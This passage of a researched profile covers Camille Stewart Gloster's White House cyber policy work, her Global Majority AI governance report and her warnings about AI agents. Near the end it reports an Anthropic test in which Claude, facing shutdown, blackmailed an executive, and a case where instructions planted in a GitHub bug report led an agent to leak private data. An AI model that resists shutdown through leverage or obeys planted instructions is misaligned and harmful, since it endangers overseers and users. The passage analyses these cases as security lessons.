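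The order also created the White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies' work. Its members were senior officials, including the National Cyber Director, or their designees. According to her biographies, Stewart Gloster served on the council, presumably representing ONCD.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement after less than 15 months. That was too short a time to judge whether the requirement made the largest models safer. On January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Inside Energy & Environment, *Trump Administration Issues AI Action Plan and Series of AI Executive Orders*, 2025).

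### How much of this was her work?

The evidence of her contribution is strongest for the workforce strategy. When she left, Coker, her superior, said she "helped author and drive the early implementation" of it and credited her with promoting products that are secure by design. He had access to the office's records, but farewell statements are rarely critical. He did not mention the AI order or the open-source initiative.

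In her own biography, *Camille Stewart Gloster*, she claims more, describing herself as "instrumental" in developing and carrying out both 2023 strategies, the AI order, a 2024 order on data security and a national strategy for technical standards. She also says she led the open-source initiative. A New York University biography, also titled *Camille Stewart Gloster*, makes nearly the same claims, but calls her part in most of these documents "integral" and says she led the workforce strategy.

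The trade press offers limited evidence of what she did. Government Technology reported that she led the workforce strategy and helped draft the cybersecurity strategy and the AI order, but its wording is close to that of the university biography, so the two may share a source. FedScoop's profile, *Camille Stewart Gloster*, credits her with a "critical role" in the cybersecurity strategy without describing her work. The 2022 announcement shows only what the White House expected of her.

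Her role in the cybersecurity strategy is plausible, because ONCD led the work and she was one of its senior officials. But she had been there only seven months when the strategy came out, and a team from many agencies had worked on it. Her claim to have led the open-source initiative also fits her post, and the Potomac Officers Club's *Deputy National Cyber Director Set to Leave White House* connects her with that work. The initiative's report on 2023 does not name a leader.

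Her contribution to the AI order is the hardest to establish. Several of its provisions fell within her area, so she very likely played a part, but no public draft or account by a colleague identifies a provision that she wrote or changed. "Helped draft" is a reasonable description of her role, and any stronger claim rests on her own account.

### What remains in late 2026

In spring 2024, shortly after leaving the White House, Stewart Gloster discussed the first year of the national cybersecurity strategy with a Politico reporter. New America's *Recapping the National Cybersecurity Strategy One Year Out* (2024) summarized the conversation. She thought cooperation with companies had made policy more practical, especially on AI, and hoped a forthcoming State Department strategy would fill the gaps in work with other countries. She said AI had changed the work of security professionals but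 not the nature of the workforce strategy.

She also predicted that a second Trump administration would keep the strategies and the main cyber offices, but might give them less money and fewer staff. The administration kept ONCD, as she predicted, but not the strategy.

On March 6, 2026, the White House replaced it with a seven-page document whose six priorities included streamlining regulation and growing the cyber workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described the document as a departure from the 2023 plan to move liability toward software developers. The new text includes a promise to "address liability", as Cybersecurity Dive reported, but in a sentence about reducing the burden on businesses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the administration had already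 dropped a Biden-era effort to impose stricter security requirements on the government's software suppliers.

The workforce goal has lasted better. The 2026 strategy includes incentives for education and training, according to TechRadar's *American power will finally stand up in cyberspace*. The emphasis on diversity conflicts with the president's January 2025 orders, but both administrations are concerned about the shortage of workers.

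Some of the open-source work can now continue whatever happens to federal policy. In 2024, the government handed Protobom to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. DHS had paid for the tool, which converts lists of a product's software components between standard formats.

The government has also returned to the security of advanced AI, with ONCD in a smaller role. An executive order of June 2, 2026, led to "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse that uses AI to help government and industry find and fix software flaws, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the Treasury leads this work and ONCD is only consulted. The order also provides for designating "covered frontier models", so the most advanced models are again a separate category in federal policy.

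That month, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between Sean Cairncross, Trump's National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross lost favor as he disagreed with other officials over AI security, according to Geller's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (2026). On November 19 the president chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead the office, according to the White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Matishak's *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (2026) reports that she is serving as acting director. The office cannot command other departments, so she will have to persuade them, as her predecessors did.

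## Advisory work and the turn to AI, since 2024

After Stewart Gloster left the White House, her advisory firm, CAS Strategies, focused its first large project on which countries get to build and govern AI. By early 2026 she was also warning companies about AI agents, which take actions in other software with little or no human approval of each step.

### Her roles since the White House

She was still running CAS Strategies in May 2026, according to *Camille Stewart Gloster*, her biography at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank. The biography also lists her as a member of the institute's Trust and Safety Advisory Group and a strategic adviser to Girl Security, a nonprofit that prepares girls and young women for national security careers. At Girl Security, she leads work to bring generations together to deal with security threats.

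She is also a non-resident senior fellow at New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security. The Reiss Center on Law and Security (2026) used that title in February, and her biography there still listed it in March. In November 2025, her own website, *Meet Camille*, listed her as an adviser to New America's #ShareTheMicInCyber fellowship and a member of the advisory boards of the Truman National Security Project and the Cybersafe Foundation.

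CAS Strategies sells advice on the risks that Stewart Gloster describes in public. After American forces struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the firm's *Newsroom* carried a warning that Iran might retaliate with a cyberattack on a water system in Georgia or a hospital in New Mexico. The piece ended with an invitation to contact the firm for help. She therefore has a commercial reason to emphasize such dangers, but the work also lets her see failures that companies don't report.

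Her advice also covers small businesses. In an article about them, she wrote that AI could help with inventory and customer service, but that learning to use it was difficult and hiring experts was expensive. A business that adopted it carelessly could lose control of its intellectual property or its customers' data, both of which her clients at MarqueLaw had needed help with.

### The Global Action Forum

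On October 21, 2024, CAS Strategies and the magazine Diplomatic Courier held the Global Action Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Washington. The forum was meant to produce proposals for an international AI summit that France was preparing to host the following February. The speakers listed in CAS Strategies' *Global Action Forum* include Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the summit, and Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public-interest AI. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, also spoke.

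The results came out on December 12. *The Global Majority AI Agenda* (Stewart Gloster and Bawa, 2024) lists contributors from 11 countries (12, according to the firm's newsroom): Barbados, Brazil, Chile, India, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Rwanda, Singapore and South Africa. Officials from France, Britain, the United States and the UN's development program and staff from Google, the Mozilla Foundation and several think tanks also came. "Global Majority" is the report's term for the countries often called the Global South.

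The organizers surveyed attendees beforehand about their countries' priorities. The main ones were a greater say in international decisions on AI and help building skills and technology at home. Nearly 60 percent chose a neutral answer on a five-point scale when asked how much priority their countries gave to AI governance. Stewart Gloster and Bawa took this to mean it was only somewhat of a priority, and warned against indifference.

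The survey was useful for planning the day's discussions, but it does not measure opinion in the Global South. The respondents had accepted an invitation to discuss AI governance, so they probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues at home did. With so few countries represented, a handful of people could also have changed the percentage considerably.

### Who is missing from AI governance

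A better-known figure in the report comes from a UN advisory body, which examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G20 principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit. Seven rich countries, including the United States, France and Japan, were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries but none of the 29 in the mainly Western group.

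Stewart Gloster and Bawa overstate this when they write that 118 UN members "have yet to participate in global AI governance". The count left out regional agreements and anything done through the UN itself. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The figure is still good evidence that a few countries dominate the smaller groups, where much of the work on the safety of advanced AI takes place.

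Most of the countries in the forum already took part in some of these groups. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Singapore had signed the Bletchley declaration. South Africa belongs to the G20, and Peru had adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. That leaves Barbados and Jamaica, so at least nine of the 11 countries were not among the 118 whose absence the report criticizes.

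### Data, minerals and infrastructure

Participants argued about whether poorer countries should share their data freely. Open data makes it easier for local researchers to build AI, but foreign companies can use it too and keep most of the profit. Cordel Green, who heads Jamaica's broadcasting regulator, asked whether the world should treat data "like air or oil".

Stewart Gloster favored an approach closer to the one used for oil. She suggested trade agreements that would let countries barter their data, or minerals used in electronics such as cobalt and tantalum, for AI infrastructure, though she acknowledged that the data would be hard to value. The report also records participants' complaints that AI hardware loses its value quickly, which is another reason for caution. A country that bartered its cobalt for a data center could be left with outdated machines in a few years, whereas selling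 the cobalt would let it buy computing power as needed.

Participants also worried about having to choose between Western and Chinese suppliers. One of their better ideas was a shared regional data center, for example in the Caribbean, where no single island could easily justify the cost.

### The three recommendations to France

The report recommended that France give the Global Majority its own program of sessions at the summit, covering all five themes, and support new mechanisms for governing AI internationally. Its most detailed recommendation was for an "AI Investment Infrastructure", a shared international resource that would combine money, equipment and training under independent management.

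The UN advisory body had already proposed a global fund for AI. Stewart Gloster and Bawa thought that money alone would not be enough, since a country with a grant for computers may still have no reliable power to run them and no engineers to use them. They wanted the investment to cover seven "foundations":

| Foundation | What it would include |
|---|---|
| Connectivity | Better internet access, including in rural areas with a specific use for AI |
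| Computing | Data centers, some of them local, to reduce dependence on foreign powers |
| Software licenses | Permission to use AI models, and software to manage the chips |
| Manufacturing | The capacity to make hardware such as chips |
| Energy | Sustainable power for data centers |
| Data | Rules for collecting and sharing data that keep the public in control |
| Talent | Education, training, and ways to keep skilled people from leaving |

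These differ enormously in cost. A country can buy software licenses this year, while an advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and needs suppliers that few countries have. The report does say each country should choose what suits it, and proposes starting with a regional pilot project on data, which is much more realistic than the full list.

It suggests federated learning as one way to share data. Suppose hospitals in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda want a model that detects tuberculosis in X-rays. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model's internal settings. The coordinator combines the changes and returns the improved model, and the process repeats. The images never leave the hospitals, but an attacker can sometimes work out details of the training data from the changes.

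Federated learning addresses privacy but not the participants' complaint about profit. A foreign company that owns the finished model can still charge the hospitals to use it. The report's other suggestions, such as licenses that specify how benefits will be shared, are more relevant to that problem.

### What the Paris summit adopted

The summit took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement called for wider access to AI and announced a platform to support public-interest AI. France and its partners also launched Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million for projects such as open data sets and tools.

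Current AI resembles the data part of the proposed AI Investment Infrastructure, and both involve a shared international resource. But $400 million would not pay for even one of the largest AI data centers, let alone power supplies and chip factories in dozens of countries. On governance, the statement supported a scientific panel and a global dialogue that the UN had already agreed to set up.

France was already working on public-interest AI when the report came out, and the UN body had called for its fund in September 2024, so the similarities are not evidence that the forum influenced the summit. Bouverot and Tisné's presence at the forum shows only that the French organizers had a chance to hear the proposals. Stewart Gloster also contributed to Compiler's *AI Action Summit Edition*, a collection on AI in Global Majority countries.

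American support became less likely soon after the forum. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development had both sent officials there, but the Trump administration closed the aid agency in 2025.

### Agents and identity

In a February 2026 interview, Stewart Gloster argued that attacks using stolen identities had overtaken malicious software as the main threat to companies, according to the notes to Data Security Decoded's *The Real Risks of Agentic AI in the Enterprise* (2026). An attacker who logs in with an employee's password may not need to install anything, so security software that looks for suspicious programs may miss the attack.

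AI agents add to the problem because they need identities too. An agent that handles refunds might have one credential for the customer database, another for the payment system and a third for email. A company with 50 such agents would have 150 credentials to protect, in addition to its employees' credentials. Security specialists call these non-human identities, a term that also covers the accounts of older, simpler programs.

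She recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. She also wanted conditional access, which can block a request based on its circumstances, such as an unfamiliar device or an unusual hour.

Multi-factor authentication helps mainly with the people who control the agents, since an agent has no phone. A company can issue the agent itself credentials that expire within minutes and work for only one task. Giving each agent its own identity also helps. An article in AI Cyber's *Winter 2026 Issue* (2026) points out that agents often use an employee's credentials, so the company can't tell afterward whether the employee or the agent changed a record.

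The AI industry accepts much of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published in June by an association of leading AI developers, warns that agents face more kinds of attack as they gain access to more tools and outside data. It describes security as a responsibility shared by developers, the companies that deploy agents, and users. That is reasonable, but it also benefits the developers, who would otherwise carry more of the blame.

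### "No exploits. Clean logs. Real harm."

AI Cyber also asked 17 experts to predict the AI security surprise of 2026. The editor's note attributes a phrase from one of the published answers to Stewart Gloster. That answer predicts that the biggest failures will come from authorized agents, not hackers, when the agents combine data and permissions they are allowed to use in ways nobody foresaw. It calls for governance that keeps learning as the boundaries between digital systems, the physical world and human behavior break down.

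A clinic that wants fewer missed appointments might give an AI agent access to its calendar, patient records and email, and tell it to write reminders that people will respond to. The agent could find that patients are more likely to come when the message mentions why the visit matters, and start including the diagnosis. If some patients share an email address with their family, and one gave a work address that an assistant also reads, relatives and colleagues could learn about several people's HIV treatment within a week.

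The agent had permission to read the records and send the messages, so there was no break-in. The logs show successful logins and ordinary emails. They may contain the text of every message, but nothing in them would trigger an alarm designed to catch intruders.

A narrower permission would have prevented this. If the email tool had accepted only a name, a time and a place, the agent could not have revealed a diagnosis. Multi-factor authentication would not have helped, because the agent's identity was genuine. Access rules are therefore the more important half of Stewart Gloster's advice for this kind of failure.

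The case also helps to explain her view that AI ethics and AI security are inseparable. A privacy specialist who asked what the reminders might reveal would also have been doing security work. Still, "inseparable" is too strong. A company can make theft less likely by recording everything its employees type, but that reduces their privacy. Ethics and security often need the same controls, though someone has to choose between them when they conflict.

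She also wants people to stay involved, and warns that removing them creates legal and operational risks. A receptionist at the clinic would probably have noticed the problem after reading the first few reminders, but one who had to approve 300 a day would soon stop reading them. Allie Howe, a security specialist writing in the same magazine, calls this approval fatigue. It makes more sense to ask for approval only when an action is unusual or hard to reverse, and to use fixed limits for the rest.

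### How well the prediction fits real cases

Stewart Gloster told a Washington conference in February 2026 about a company she had advised whose AI agent flooded its customers with notifications, according to CyberScoop's *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy could cost it the global market*. She compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a system with traffic. The customers were upset, but the company could not switch the agent off without losing a critical function.

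This matches part of the prediction, since an authorized agent caused harm without an attacker. But the harm was obvious to the customers, and it was far less serious than the theft of their data would have been. The company is anonymous, and the only account comes from its paid adviser. It is still good practice for a company to have another way to do the work before it gives a critical job to an agent.

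A test by the AI developer Anthropic in June 2025 was more alarming. Anthropic gave its model Claude access to the email of an executive at a simulated company who planned to shut the model down. Claude found evidence of an affair and used it to blackmail the executive. It didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because it already had permission to read and send email. Howe suggests that such an agent should have had read-only access or needed approval before sending anything. The test shows that ordinary permissions can be enough for serious misconduct, but the researchers had designed the situation to put the model under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in real companies.

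Other cases in the magazine still involve attackers. In May 2025, researchers showed that instructions planted by an attacker in a public bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could make an agent use its own valid permissions to copy information from private projects and publish it. Ari Marzuk, a security researcher, found more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools. The most common type was command injection, which lets an attacker get a program to run unwanted commands and is much older than AI agents.

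These cases support a more modest version of the prediction. Companies now have to prepare for damage by agents acting within their permissions, as well as for the usual attacks. She gives no figures for the number or cost of incidents, which would be needed to judge whether such damage will exceed the damage from hacking.

### Rules for AI, and the solar article

At the February conference, Stewart Gloster said that only a few companies "recognize that security is performance", meaning that an AI system is not working well if it behaves unsafely. She said many others just want to move fast. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress argue that new regulation would slow innovation and make American companies less competitive. CyberScoop also quoted Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, who took the opposite view that weak U.S. rules could make American AI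 harder to sell in places with higher standards, such as Europe.

She expected the courts to settle who is liable when AI systems fail, and thought this was a poor way to do it. A judge has to decide the case at hand, and an unusual case can produce a rule that works badly for everyone else. Legislation can deal with the whole problem at once, as the 2023 cybersecurity strategy had tried to do for software. But lawmakers have to guess which failures will matter, and because AI changes so quickly, a few court cases might give them better information.

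In the meantime, she said, the federal government was pushing responsibility for security down to the states. In an article for the law and policy site Just Security, she and Michael Razeeq apply similar thinking to the power grid. They argue that state legislatures could turn solar energy from a national security liability into a dependable source of power, according to the summary in the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *In the media*. Solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, and manufacturers can update or control many of these over the internet. As with an AI agent, the owner has deliberately let the equipment into an important system, so someone has to limit what it can do there as well as check who gets in.
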